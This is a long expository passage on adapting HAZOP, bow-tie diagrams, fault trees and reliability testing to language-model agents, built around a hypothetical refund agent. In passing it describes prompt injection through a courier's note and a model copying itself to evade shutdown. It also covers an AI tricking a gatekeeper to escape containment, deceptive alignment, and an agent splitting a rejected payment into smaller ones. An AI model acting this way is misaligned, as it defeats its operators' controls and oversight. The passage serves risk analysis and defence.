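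The guide word "other than" works when somebody has defined what the receiver of a message expects. In Guiochet's study of the first factory robot, it was the most productive guide word for messages when the analyst applied it to their contents, with 98 meaningful results from 112 attempts. There it meant that the contents differed in type or number from what the receiver expected.

### Open-ended behaviour and design intent

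Qi and colleagues say HAZOP assumes that problems can arise only when something departs from the intended design. In the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, the team starts from a full description of the process, but a general-purpose assistant has no such description. McDermid and colleagues say that "deviation" works for conventional systems because their tight scope makes it easier to say what a system is deviating from.

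AI developers do write down what they want from their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, contains objectives, rules and default behaviours, but these differ in how much they help a HAZOP. A rule that protects people's privacy gives a clear deviation, such as a reply that reveals a private address, while an objective to benefit humanity doesn't, because almost any sentence might or might not serve it. Open-ended behaviour therefore has a partial design intent, with limits that the model should never cross but no right output decided in advance within them.

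Context makes deviations harder to identify in a language model's output, because the same sentence can be right in one conversation and harmful in another. "You have 60 days to return it" is correct for a lamp and wrong for a clearance item, whereas a pressure of eight bar in a given pipe is either within the design range or outside it.

A team could accept this and use the guide words only to start a conversation. Menon and Rainer (2025) do this in X-HAZOP, a family of methods that covers people and processes as well as technology. They care more about the creative discussion a word provokes than about applying each word by rote. This is a sensible way to look for hazards in a chatbot's prose, but it gives up complete coverage. According to the Ministry of Defence's guidance, guide words are valuable because they are supposed to ensure that coverage. After a good discussion of "other than",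 the team will have a list of worrying replies but no way of knowing how much it has missed.

### Narrowing the task

A designer can restore the design intent by limiting what the system does. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025) analyses a phone agent that is much more limited than a modern chatbot. Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service use it to call patients after cataract surgery. It confirms who the patient is, asks about five symptoms, such as severe pain or flashing lights, and decides whether the patient should go back to the hospital. A machine-learning classifier sorts each spoken answer into one of a set of intents.

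Aftab used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for software. Its guide words are omission, commission (providing something unintended), early, late and value. He mapped the flows of information through the system and applied each word to each flow. A "value" failure in the classifier's output meant that the classifier had misunderstood the patient, perhaps because it had too few training examples, which could lead to a wrong referral decision. He recommended more training data and a fallback for answers the classifier was unsure about. Most of the failures that could endanger patients began in the part of the software that interprets speech.

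The analysis also covered the clinical supervisor who reviews doubtful calls. She might enter no decision, enter one before the summary was ready, or enter the wrong one. Aftab suggested locking the fields until the summary appears.

The guide words worked here because every flow had a small number of possible values. A patient either reports severe pain or doesn't, and the agent records it correctly or incorrectly. The hazard log had four entries: failing to refer a patient with symptoms, referring a patient unnecessarily, referring a patient too late, and mistaking one patient for another. None of them covers a patient who mentions chest pain during the call, although the supervisor might notice if the software flagged the conversation. Two clinical stakeholders and one technical stakeholder assessed the results in interviews. Their opinions are some evidence that the hazards are realistic,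 but they can't show that the list is complete.

A company usually chooses a language model because it can handle customer requests that nobody planned for, and narrowing the task removes that advantage. The shop could replace its agent with a menu, which would be easier to analyse with HAZOP but would serve customers less well.

### Writing the intent down

A team can also keep the language model and describe what it should do in each foreseeable situation. Lim, He and colleagues (2025), in *MATRIX*, did this for models that interview patients about their symptoms. Developers, a clinician and a safety practitioner listed 17 types of patient input and wrote 28 expected behaviours, such as recognising an emergency or refusing an unsafe request. They then applied SHARD to each behaviour and obtained 40 hazardous scenarios, such as giving incorrect emergency advice. (Lim and colleagues call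 SHARD a variant of FMEA. Aftab's label fits better, since the method starts from intended behaviour.)

This is the closest published work to a HAZOP of a language model's conversation, although it analysed a type of task rather than a particular product in use. It also turned the worksheet into tests. A language model played the patient in 2,100 simulated conversations with five other models, and another model judged whether a hazard had occurred.

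Lim and colleagues tested possible judges on 240 written conversations, 160 of them containing hazards. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 99.9% of the hazardous conversations, compared with 95% for clinicians. The model and the clinicians each correctly passed 84% of the 80 safe conversations, wrongly flagging about 13. The hazards may have been unusually easy to spot, because a language model had inserted them on request.

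All six candidate judges scored perfectly when the patient disagreed with the agent's summary. Patient chitchat was much harder, and GPT-4o scored 0.70 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed hazards and false alarms. Lim and colleagues suggest that the difficult cases need subtler reasoning about context. The result fits the argument about design intent, since small talk has many correct responses and a disputed summary has a fairly obvious one.

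For the refund agent, the shop might write, "If a customer says that a manager has approved a refund, hand the conversation to an employee." The guide words then give specific deviations again. Under "no", the agent doesn't hand over the conversation, under "as well as" it hands it over and also pays the refund, and under "late" it hands it over after promising the money.

The drawback is that the list of inputs, rather than the model's output, becomes open-ended. Lim and colleagues drew their 17 types from expert knowledge, earlier deployments and unusual cases, but a patient can always say something that fits none of them. A written intent can also be wrong. Suppose the shop requires a photograph of the damage for every refund. An agent that follows the rule will refuse a blind customer who can't take one, and a HAZOP will find no deviation. McDermid and colleagues note that carmakers now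 have a separate standard for whether the intended function is itself safe.

### Analysing tool calls instead of prose

For an agent, a team can apply the guide words to the tool calls and use other methods for most of the text the agent writes. This focuses the work on the steps that move money or disclose records. It also suits the available controls, because software can check an amount far more reliably than a paragraph.

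The shop could make the guide words applicable to part of the reply by moving its important contents out of the prose. For example, the model could choose a decision from a fixed list, the order system could supply the amount and the deadline, and ordinary software could put these into a standard sentence. The model would still write the greeting and the explanation, where a mistake usually matters less. This prose would still need other safeguards, because the explanation could contradict the standard sentence or include another customer's address.

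The approach depends on narrow tools. A coding agent often works through a shell, where one command can delete a folder, install a program or send a file to a stranger. "Other than the intended command" is then as vague as "other than the intended reply", so guide words applied to a shell would have given a team little help in predicting the destructive operations that Al Hasan and Biswas collected. If a developer replaces the shell with separate tools for running tests, editing files in one folder and installing approved packages, each call has a specific intended result to which a team can apply the guide words.

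## Bow-tie diagrams drawn with developers of AI agents

A HAZOP of the refund agent's tool calls gives the shop a list of deviations, each with a control. A bow-tie diagram can then show how the controls for one unwanted event fit together. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies the techniques to power plants in this order, using HAZOP to identify deviations and their causes and the bow-tie to map the barriers.

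The best evidence on bow-ties for AI agents comes from an interview study at IBM. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked 35 developers from different product teams to draw a bow-tie for a product they had worked on. All had tried to deal with risks in an agent that other people use. Seven worked on customer support, seven on information technology and six on corporate services. The rest worked in areas such as banking, sales and law.

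### How the interviews worked

Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles that mattered most for the product from a list of eight that included accountability and fairness. The developer then rated how relevant the risks under those principles were. The risks came from the AI Risk Atlas, an existing catalogue.

The interview took about an hour and had three parts. In the first, the interviewer asked the developer to recall a recent team discussion about a risk under each principle. In the second, the developer ranked five risks and explained the order. The researchers had picked these five at random from the risks the developer had rated relevant.

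In the last step, the developer chose one of the five ranked risks that the team had tried to reduce, put it in the centre of a bow-tie diagram on an online whiteboard and added its causes. For each cause, the interviewer asked which preventive controls the team had applied, what had made them difficult and what the team had given up for them. They then did the same for the consequences, and the interviewer also asked who would be affected.

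Lee and colleagues print the lists of five risks from which the developers chose what to put in the centre, but don't report how many chose each risk. The two most common risks, each on 15 of the 35 lists, were actions that nobody can explain or trace and leaks of confidential information to outside tools. Others included invented tool calls, needlessly repeated actions and attacks on the resources an agent uses.

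Only one list included job losses. Only three developers had chosen the principle that covers jobs, human agency and the environment, so almost none of the developers could have drawn a bow-tie about job losses. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers pay more attention to risks close to the product than to wider social harms. The developers chose the principles themselves, but the procedure then excluded anything they had not chosen from the ranking and the diagram.

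### What each part of the interview brought out

In response to the opening questions, 19 developers raised concerns about inaccurate models, whose errors build up over many steps, and 16 about actions that nobody could explain or trace. Eight worried that agents would break the rules in their instructions. One of them said that such constraints "are not really constraints", which is also true of the refund agent's written 100-dollar limit.

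Developers ranked a risk high if it threatened the quality of the agent's work (14 developers), users' willingness to adopt it (13) or compliance with regulations (11). Some also ranked risks higher if they didn't know how to reduce them, and lower if the remedy was easy. Developers could therefore rank a risk lower because they trusted a control that nobody had yet drawn on a diagram. For example, one developer was less concerned about invented tool calls because the team used an established prompting method and larger models.

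Drawing the bow-tie led developers to discuss controls and their drawbacks. The interviewer's script included questions about trade-offs only in this part, so many of the complaints about drawbacks probably came from it. Twenty-two developers said controls added engineering work, and 12 said controls reduced the agent's performance.

It's unclear how much drawing the diagrams helped, because the interviewer asked about every cause and consequence in turn and no comparison group answered the same questions without a diagram. A plain list of causes might have worked as well. But going path by path makes it harder to answer vaguely, because a developer has to say which cause a control is meant to stop.

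### The controls that developers described

Lee and colleagues analysed the controls in the diagrams, and not the causes or consequences. These were among the main ones.

| Control | Developers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, responses or output formats | 15 | A team replaced a flexible agent with a predefined workflow |
| Checks on the agent's actions | 14 | A second agent checks that an explanation matches the recommended steps |
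| Ordinary software practice | 14 | Backups, monitoring, code review |
| Traces, notices and source references | 13 | Users can see what information the agent relied on |
| Filters on data going in or out | 11 | Software replaces personal details with dummy data |
| Access control | 9 | The agent can read only what its user may read |
| Fewer or narrower tools | 8 | Each tool has one specific purpose |
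| Human approval | 7 | The user confirms a deletion before it happens |
| Narrower goals | 5 | The agent gets easier problems |
| Time or step limits | 3 | The software stops an agent that has run for too many rounds |

These numbers don't show how common the controls are, because each diagram covered only one risk. A developer who drew a bow-tie about inaccurate answers might never have mentioned the product's access controls. Lee and colleagues also don't separate controls that prevent the event from controls that limit its consequences, which is the main distinction in a bow-tie. Judging by the descriptions, most of the controls act before the event. Backups and reversible actions are among the few that help afterwards, and two developers pointed out that an agent can't undo everything it does.

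Many of the controls work by reducing the agent's autonomy. A predefined workflow, for example, is more predictable because the agent no longer chooses what to do next. One developer said that a tool loses value as the team limits it, and that developers "desperately need" better ways of steering agents.

### The controls they lacked

Thirteen developers said that agents were too new for mature controls to exist. The controls they had often covered only some cases; for instance, a team couldn't provide a backup for every tool. Six said that their controls reduced a risk without removing it, and one of them called the disclaimer they relied on "a crappy solution".

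The most common complaint, from 17 developers, was that the controls were inconsistent, because many run on language models. A second model that checks the first can also give different answers to the same question. One developer called this "another point of failure".

Ten developers couldn't assess their risks well enough to know which controls they needed. One, who worked on a legal compliance agent, said there was almost no way to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Another needed test examples from a client and struggled to get enough.

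Some reasons were not technical. Ten developers said other business priorities came first, nine mentioned time pressure, and 15 said a risk was at least partly someone else's responsibility. One team had to work around a security flaw in a tool it depended on because the team responsible for the tool didn't consider the flaw a priority.

The study probably understates the gaps. Developers could only choose a risk that their team had already tried to reduce, so nobody drew a bow-tie for a risk without any controls. All the participants worked for one company, which had an AI ethics board. The researchers relied on the participants' descriptions of the controls and did not check whether the controls worked.

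### Earlier proposals for AI companies

Before this study, researchers had recommended bow-ties to AI companies but had only sketched examples. Koessler and Schuett gave two in 2023. In one, the central event is a model copying itself during or just after training. This could happen if the model has access to extra hardware or persuades someone to provide it. Barriers include physically separating the computers from other networks and requiring several people to approve access. If the model copies itself, it might escape a shutdown, or people might not know whether they had found every copy. Automatic searches for copies and a response plan would limit the damage.

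In their other, more ordinary example, users get around the limits on how many requests they can send to a model, perhaps by opening several accounts or stealing other people's access keys. The company could limit the number of devices per key. If some users still got through, they could collect enough answers to train a model of their own, so the company would also need alerts for unusual activity and a way to suspend accounts.

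Touzet and colleagues present a bow-tie in one cell of a table in their December 2025 review. Its central event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. The causes include rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but doesn't. The barriers before the event include red teaming and limits on computing power, and the barriers after the event include an internationally coordinated shutdown and human oversight.

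This sketch doesn't attach barriers to particular paths, so a reader can't tell which barrier is meant to stop which cause. It's also hard to see how human oversight could limit the consequences once people have lost control, since losing oversight is a large part of the central event.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses a model providing dangerous information about weapons as its central event, and lists censoring the output among the controls that act afterwards. But if the censoring works, the user never gets the information. A filter belongs on the right of the diagram if the event is the model writing the text, and on the left if the event is the user reading it, so the team has to decide which event it means before drawing the diagram.

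The Alignment Forum post *Embedding safety in ML development* used a bow-tie diagram for the deployment of misaligned agents, with barriers against "optimization and influence". It argues that completely removing either optimization or influence would in theory be enough for safety, but that developers will keep building strong systems because weak ones are less useful. The IBM developers faced the same tradeoff between safety and usefulness in a small commercial setting.

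None of these sketches shows what a company had in place. In June 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found that the companies building the most advanced models didn't describe any structured hazard analysis in detail. The IBM diagrams are more informative here because they include controls that teams had tried on real products.

### A bow-tie for the refund agent

Suppose the shop draws a bow-tie whose central event is the agent ordering a refund that the policy doesn't allow. At that point the shop has lost control of the decision, but the money hasn't left its account, so a barrier can still help. The table gives two causes and two consequences, with a barrier on each path. For each barrier, it also gives an escalation factor (a reason the barrier might fail) and a way to test the barrier.

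| Path | Barrier | Escalation factor | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: a customer falsely says that a manager approved 400 dollars | The refund tool rejects amounts over 100 dollars | An engineer raises the limit for a sale and forgets to lower it | Send a 400-dollar command straight to the tool |
| Cause: a courier's note tells the agent to refund the order | The lookup tool passes on only the delivery status and date | A new courier company writes its notes in the status field | Put an instruction in a test order and check what reaches the model |
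| Consequence: the shop loses the money | The payment software holds each refund for a day so that an employee can cancel it | Nobody reviews refunds at weekends | Mix known bad refunds with good ones and count how many the employee catches |
| Consequence: customers share the trick and others copy it | The tool stops automatic refunds once they reach 2,000 dollars in a day | Customers spread their claims over several days | Simulate a rush of claims |

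Even this small diagram shows that both barriers on the left are ordinary software, and that the only barrier against losing the money on a single refund is an employee's attention.

But the barrier on the first path is only partial. It stops a false claim for 400 dollars but not one for 90. A bow-tie diagram shows a barrier as either present or absent, so readers can easily mistake a partial barrier for a complete one. The shop could split this cause into large and small claims, which would show that the path for small claims has no barrier on the left.

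### Speed and simplicity

Bow-ties are quick to draw. The IBM developers drew theirs in part of an hour-long interview, whereas each STPA of the text-to-image system took 10 to 12 hours. This comparison overstates the difference, because each bow-tie covered one risk and each STPA covered a whole scope. Still, a small team could draw a bow-tie for its worst hazard in an afternoon. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* points out that engineers, operators and managers can all read the diagrams. This would help the shop, where the person who decides whether to pay for weekend reviews may never have seen the software.

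Koessler and Schuett warn that companies need to protect some bow-ties because they would help attackers. The diagrams are easy to read, so a dishonest customer who saw the refund agent's bow-tie would learn to ask for less than 100 dollars.

A bow-tie also treats every path as a simple chain. Koessler and Schuett say it ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls. One IBM developer described such an interaction in an agent that could read a confidential sales database and use Google Search. Either tool was acceptable alone, but the agent could leak the data by using one after the other, so the team stopped it from combining them. A bow-tie that listed the tools as separate causes would not show this risk.

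Barriers can have drawbacks that the diagram doesn't show. Holding every refund for a day also delays refunds to honest customers, some of whom may write again and get a second refund. The shop would need another bow-tie, with a wrongly refused or delayed refund in the centre, to see how its barriers affect honest customers.

Koessler and Schuett add that a bow-tie often makes existing knowledge explicit without producing new knowledge. The IBM interviews were bound to do this because the interviewer asked about controls the teams had already applied. If nobody at the shop has thought of an instruction hidden in a courier's note, the diagram will omit that path. Guide words and reports of past incidents are better sources of unfamiliar causes, and the shop could use them before it starts drawing. For complicated risks, Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a bow-tie and continuing with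 STPA.

### Testing the barriers

A control shown on a bow-tie diagram may not work. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that risk standards require organisations to consider how well controls work and whether they might fail. In older industries, people know the limits of common controls from long experience. For the most advanced AI systems, Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence on controls "severely limited", because many controls are recent and some have no record of sustained use.

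In the IBM study, Lee and colleagues don't describe any team that tested its barriers one by one. Developers did test their products and review their code, and one team found during testing that an attacker could take over the computer running its agent. But the study reports that developers lacked reliable ways to check whether a control was reducing the risk once the product was in use.

*ReSonAte* (2021), a method for other autonomous systems, shows how such results could enter a bow-tie. It gives each cause an expected rate and each barrier a probability of success, and both can change with current conditions, such as a fault in the system or a change in its surroundings. The method wasn't designed for language models, but the idea suits them. For example, the employee who reviews the shop's refunds might catch nine bad ones out of ten on a quiet day and five out of ten after a holiday.

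A few controls for language models already have measured success rates. The detector of ungrounded tool calls described earlier, for example, catches 39% of them. A team could write this rate beside the detector on a bow-tie diagram to show readers that most ungrounded calls get past it.

Each barrier needs its own test because a working barrier can hide a fault in another. If the model always refuses to pay 400 dollars during testing, the refund tool's limit is never tested. The shop should therefore send the payment command directly to the tool, without the model. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the software or the supplier replaces the model. Koessler and Schuett similarly recommend adding to the diagram the maintenance, audits and inspections that keep the controls working.

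Testing barriers separately can still give false confidence, because barriers on separate paths may depend on the same thing. The refund limit and the daily cap are both part of the refund tool, so a careless rewrite of that tool could remove both. Two checks that use the same language model may miss the same trick. In Koessler and Schuett's example of a model copying itself, access controls appear on both sides of the diagram, so a person who switched them off would weaken both prevention and response. Common-cause failures like these make all the barriers much more likely to fail together than you would estimate from testing each one separately.

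*Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) proposes drawing barriers with the same logic symbols as faults and attacks. The diagram can then show what causes a barrier to fail, including causes shared by several barriers. The shop could get much of the benefit without the symbols by listing the software, people and suppliers that each barrier relies on, then looking for names that appear under more than one barrier.

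## Fault trees for AI systems and the missing failure statistics

A list of the software, people and suppliers behind each barrier can show that two barriers share a weakness, but not how much that weakness adds to the risk. A fault tree can show how much, if the frequencies of its basic causes are known. Almost nobody has records of these frequencies for language models, so most researchers working on fault trees for AI look for substitutes or ways to do without them.

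### A fault tree for a superintelligence catastrophe

An early fault tree for AI, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), traces a global catastrophe back to its possible causes. The catastrophe is caused by a hypothetical superintelligence, which Barrett and Baum define as an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. It produces ever more intelligent successors, a process they call takeoff, until one can dominate the world and uses that power to cause the catastrophe.

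An AND gate sits beneath the top event, which occurs only if the superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity and its actions are unsafe. Each of these two branches needs three conditions, so all six must hold.

| Branch | Condition | What the tree or its text adds |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | A takeoff to superintelligence is possible | Some researchers doubt it |
| Decisive advantage | Someone builds a seed AI | A new design, a copy of a human brain in software, or some other route |
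| Decisive advantage | Containment fails | Nobody restricts the AI, or it escapes, perhaps by tricking a gatekeeper |
| Unsafe actions | People fail to make its goals safe | No attempt, a flawed theory, a coding error or sabotage |
| Unsafe actions | The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | Researchers disagree on whether intelligence leads to cooperation |
| Unsafe actions | Nothing deters it | Possibly nothing could |

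Removing any one condition prevents the top event, just as keeping the pipe dry did in the pipeline example. Barrett and Baum also marked where people could intervene. For instance, boards that review risky research could stop some projects from building a seed AI, and funding for safety research could help developers make the AI's goals safe.

They treated every event in the tree as true or false and assigned no probabilities, because they thought sound numbers would take significant further research. Filling in numbers casually would be misleading. Giving each of the six conditions an even chance and multiplying them yields 1.6%, but this assumes the conditions are independent. They are related, since an AI that can persuade people to release it from containment is probably also hard to deter.

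Barrett and Baum were also unsure about some of the gates. Developers might make an AI's goals safe through measures they build in before the takeoff or through measures they take during it. If either kind is enough, safety fails only when both fail, which calls for an AND gate. If both kinds are needed, safety fails when either one fails, which calls for an OR gate. They labelled this gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each version a probability. If each kind of measure independently failed half the time, the chance that safety fails would be 25% with the AND gate and 75% with the OR gate.

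Their account of containment contains a similar ambiguity that they don't mention. They write that containment fails if limits on the takeoff fail *or* if restrictions on the finished superintelligence fail. They then restate the condition as a takeoff *and* a failure of the restrictions. Under the OR wording, perfect restrictions would be useless once the takeoff had happened, which can't be what they meant. Such a slip is easier to catch in a fault tree than in an essay, which is a good reason to draw a tree even without numbers.

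The tree would also be hard to quantify. The branch on human attempts to make goals safe has 30 basic events, because there are three approaches, each with five ways to fail in either of two periods. Many layers also include a catch-all such as "other seed AI", which keeps the tree formally complete, but nobody can estimate the probability of something unspecified.

### From scenario steps to risk figures

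*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) presents a method that does produce numbers. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett of the 2016 tree.) The goal was to make estimates such as "a 10% chance of more than a billion dollars of damage a year". AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, but the same ability can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it and against what. There is also a legal reason to try to estimate risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them.

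In this method, risk is the product of how often someone starts a chain of events, how likely the chain is to succeed, and how much harm results. For deliberate misuse, the frequency is the number of people who try multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 customers try to cheat the refund agent three times a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs 90 dollars. The shop loses 2,700 dollars a year. If customers start using a chatbot to write their claims, the number who try, the attempts each makes and the success rate might each double, which would raise the loss eightfold to 21,600 dollars. The method's term for such an increase is "uplift".

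Murray and colleagues tested the approach mainly on criminal and state-backed attacks on computer systems. It has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gave 560 combinations. They kept those that past incidents and plausibility suggested were most important.
2. **Break each scenario into steps.** They work backwards from the harm, much as in a fault tree, until an expert could estimate each step.
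3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** The sources are historical rates, case studies and incident reports.
4. **Choose indicators.** These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models.
5. **Ask experts what the indicators imply.** For each step, experts say how likely success would be if the hardest task the AI model could reliably solve were a particular benchmark task. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
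6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which gives a spread of possible losses instead of one figure.

In the fifth step, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts work alone first, then discuss and revise their answers. Anyone can then use a new AI model's benchmark results to look up the estimates. Murray and colleagues preferred benchmarks to red teaming and to studies of how much AI helps people, because benchmarks are cheaper and work across many models.

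They also ran a small check on the third step. Before sending one reviewer his twelve probabilities, they falsified three of them and the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is mild evidence that reviewers pay attention, but the check covered only one reviewer, and it is easier to notice that a probability is wrong than to know the right one.

Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and show where a control would help most. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts may each imagine a different way of carrying out a step, and multiplying their estimates can then describe an attack that nobody could carry out. Broad steps avoid this because everyone estimates the same outcome.

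The third step is hard to apply to accidents. Murray and colleagues say that a scenario in which people lose control of an AI has no AI-free version for comparison. The refund agent is easier, because employees handled refunds before the shop installed it, and their mistakes could serve as the baseline.

### A fault tree for the refund agent

Suppose the shop has added a checker, a second language model that reads every proposed refund and can block it. The top event is that the shop pays a refund because of a misleading instruction, such as a courier's note telling the agent to refund the order. Three things have to happen, so they belong under an AND gate. The figures are again invented:

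- A misleading instruction arrives in a conversation: 0.01.
- The agent follows it: 0.05.
- The checker misses it: 0.1.

If the events are independent, the probability is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00005, or 5 cases in 100,000 conversations.

The 0.1 is the doubtful figure. The shop got it by testing the checker on misleading instructions in general, but the tree should use the checker's miss rate on instructions that have already fooled the agent. If the two models learned from similar text, the same wording may fool both, which is a common-cause failure. If the checker misses 60% of these cases, the result is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0003, or 30 cases in 100,000, six times the risk calculated with 0.1.

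The table shows what happens to the 1,000 misleading instructions in 100,000 conversations.

| | Independent: checker catches it | Independent: checker misses it | Shared weakness: checker catches it | Shared weakness: checker misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent follows it (50) | 45 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Agent ignores it (950) | 855 | 95 | 880 | 70 |
| Total (1,000) | 900 | 100 | 900 | 100 |

Whether or not the models share the weakness, the agent follows 50 of 1,000 misleading instructions and the checker misses 100, so testing each model separately would not reveal it. The shop has to send the same misleading instructions to both models and count how often they fail together. A thousand such tests would give about 5 joint failures without the shared weakness and about 30 with it, a large enough difference to notice.

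The analyst can then add the shared weakness to the tree as a separate cause. Suppose that 28 of every 1,000 misleading instructions use a trick that always fools both models, and that the models otherwise fail independently at rates that keep the totals in the table. The trick then causes 28 of the 30 payments, and coincidental failures cause about two. A third language model with the same weakness would hardly help. A better safeguard would be ordinary software that refuses any refund for which the customer hasn't filed a claim.

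Real agents do seem to overlook errors they could have caught. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined agents that failed on long tasks. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it, so agents did not act on available evidence in about 63% of the failures. This figure can't replace the 0.6 in the tree, because a sample of failed runs leaves out the cases in which an agent noticed the evidence and saved the task. But it is a reason not to assume independence. Reid and colleagues also write that an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed output as a valid premise, where a human colleague might question it.

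An event tree uses the same figures in the opposite direction. It starts with the 1,000 misleading instructions and splits them at each safeguard. The agent ignores 950, the checker blocks 20 of the remaining 50, and the shop pays 30 refunds. The shop could add the one-day hold on payments as another branch. If an employee caught nine in ten bad refunds during the hold, 3 would remain.

An event tree assumes that the analyst has drawn every branch. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems can generate new failure paths that standard diagrams don't capture. For example, an analyst might draw a branch in which the refund tool rejects a 250-dollar payment and the incident ends. An agent that keeps trying until it completes the task might then send the money in three smaller payments, even though the tool rejected the first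 one as the tree assumed.

### How many clean tests a low rate takes

The shop might try to avoid these difficulties by testing the complete system until it is satisfied that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is only 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p:

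(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 30 in 100,000 |
| 60,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A shop with 5,000 conversations a month would need five years to collect that many from real use. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 475,000 trials.

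These numbers of trials are only enough to show that the rate is below a limit, and measuring it precisely takes far more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million trials, the same number that Boeing gave for direct simulation in the 1960s.

A fault tree reduces the amount of testing needed because each step fails much more often than the whole chain. With a few thousand tests, the shop can learn how the two models respond to misleading instructions, but it needs real conversations to learn how often such instructions arrive.

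The 3/n rule also requires representative, independent trials, which are hard to obtain for a language model. Suppose the shop produces its 300,000 test messages by changing the names and prices in 300 templates. If the agent handles all versions of a template alike, the shop has learned little more than it would from 300 trials, and the upper bound is closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 100,000. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, likewise notes that 2,000 related responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

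Somebody also has to recognise the failures. If a reviewer or a program catches only 60% of them, 300,000 apparently clean trials support an upper bound of about 1 in 60,000 on the failure rate. That bound is optimistic because it assumes the misses are random. Zhao cites a study in which newer models gave more plausible wrong answers and people overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions.

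Over five years, the shop's supplier would almost certainly replace the model, which would make the trials outdated, as it can with an STPA. Zhao cites researchers who found large differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

Dishonest customers cause the most serious problem because they don't send messages at random. A customer who finds a trick that fools both models will use it every time. For that customer's conversations, all three probabilities in the tree become 1, even if the average over past conversations was 0.0003. More testing with ordinary messages won't reveal this, so the shop also needs red teamers to look for such tricks. Red teamers produce examples of failures instead of a failure rate.

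### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

The average rate can mislead even without an attacker. Kim and colleagues gave three small models school mathematics problems, making about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing names and numbers. They took the majority answer from repeated attempts. The failures were concentrated on particular values.

| Model | Value in the problem | Share of the model's failures on that problem |
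|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | One cup of water | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b, at low reasoning effort | The fraction 2/7 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | An area of 35 | 81% |

In one example, gpt-oss-20b calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Qwen often treated a question about a recipe's ratio of teaspoons to cups as a unit conversion.

Taking the majority answer removed the occasional slips but not these repeated errors, so the remaining failures became even more concentrated. Several runs of one model are therefore not independent components in a fault tree. A majority vote will nearly always correct a sum that the model gets wrong by chance in one attempt out of ten, but if the model gets 2/7 wrong most of the time, the vote will usually give the wrong answer too.

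Kim and colleagues used the pattern to test models with fewer runs. Their program starts with ordinary sampling, learns which values tend to cause failures, and then tests those values more often. To correct for the extra tests, it gives each failure less weight. If it draws a value 50 times as often as ordinary sampling would, each failure on that value counts as one fiftieth. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer model runs for an equally precise estimate. It also detected differences that ordinary scores miss. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate failed 0.025% and 0.061% of the time.

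The results come from small models and nine problem templates with a known right answer. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures to study, so the strongest models might show a different pattern. To use the weighting, the shop would have to describe its conversations by properties such as the age of the order and the type of product, and know how common each value is. It could do this for the order data but would find it very hard for the wording of customers' messages.

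Clustering changes how the shop should respond to a failure. If the agent miscalculates the deadline for every order delivered on 29 February, its error rate over four years looks very low, but every one of those customers gets a wrong answer. The shop should identify the date that causes the error and have ordinary software calculate the deadline, rather than try to lower the average error rate.

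### The same model with different users

Zhao argues that a language model has no single reliability, because the failure rate depends on the operational profile and on what users count as a failure. The idea comes from ordinary software. In a 1980s IBM study, about a third of the faults in nine large products each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing one that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

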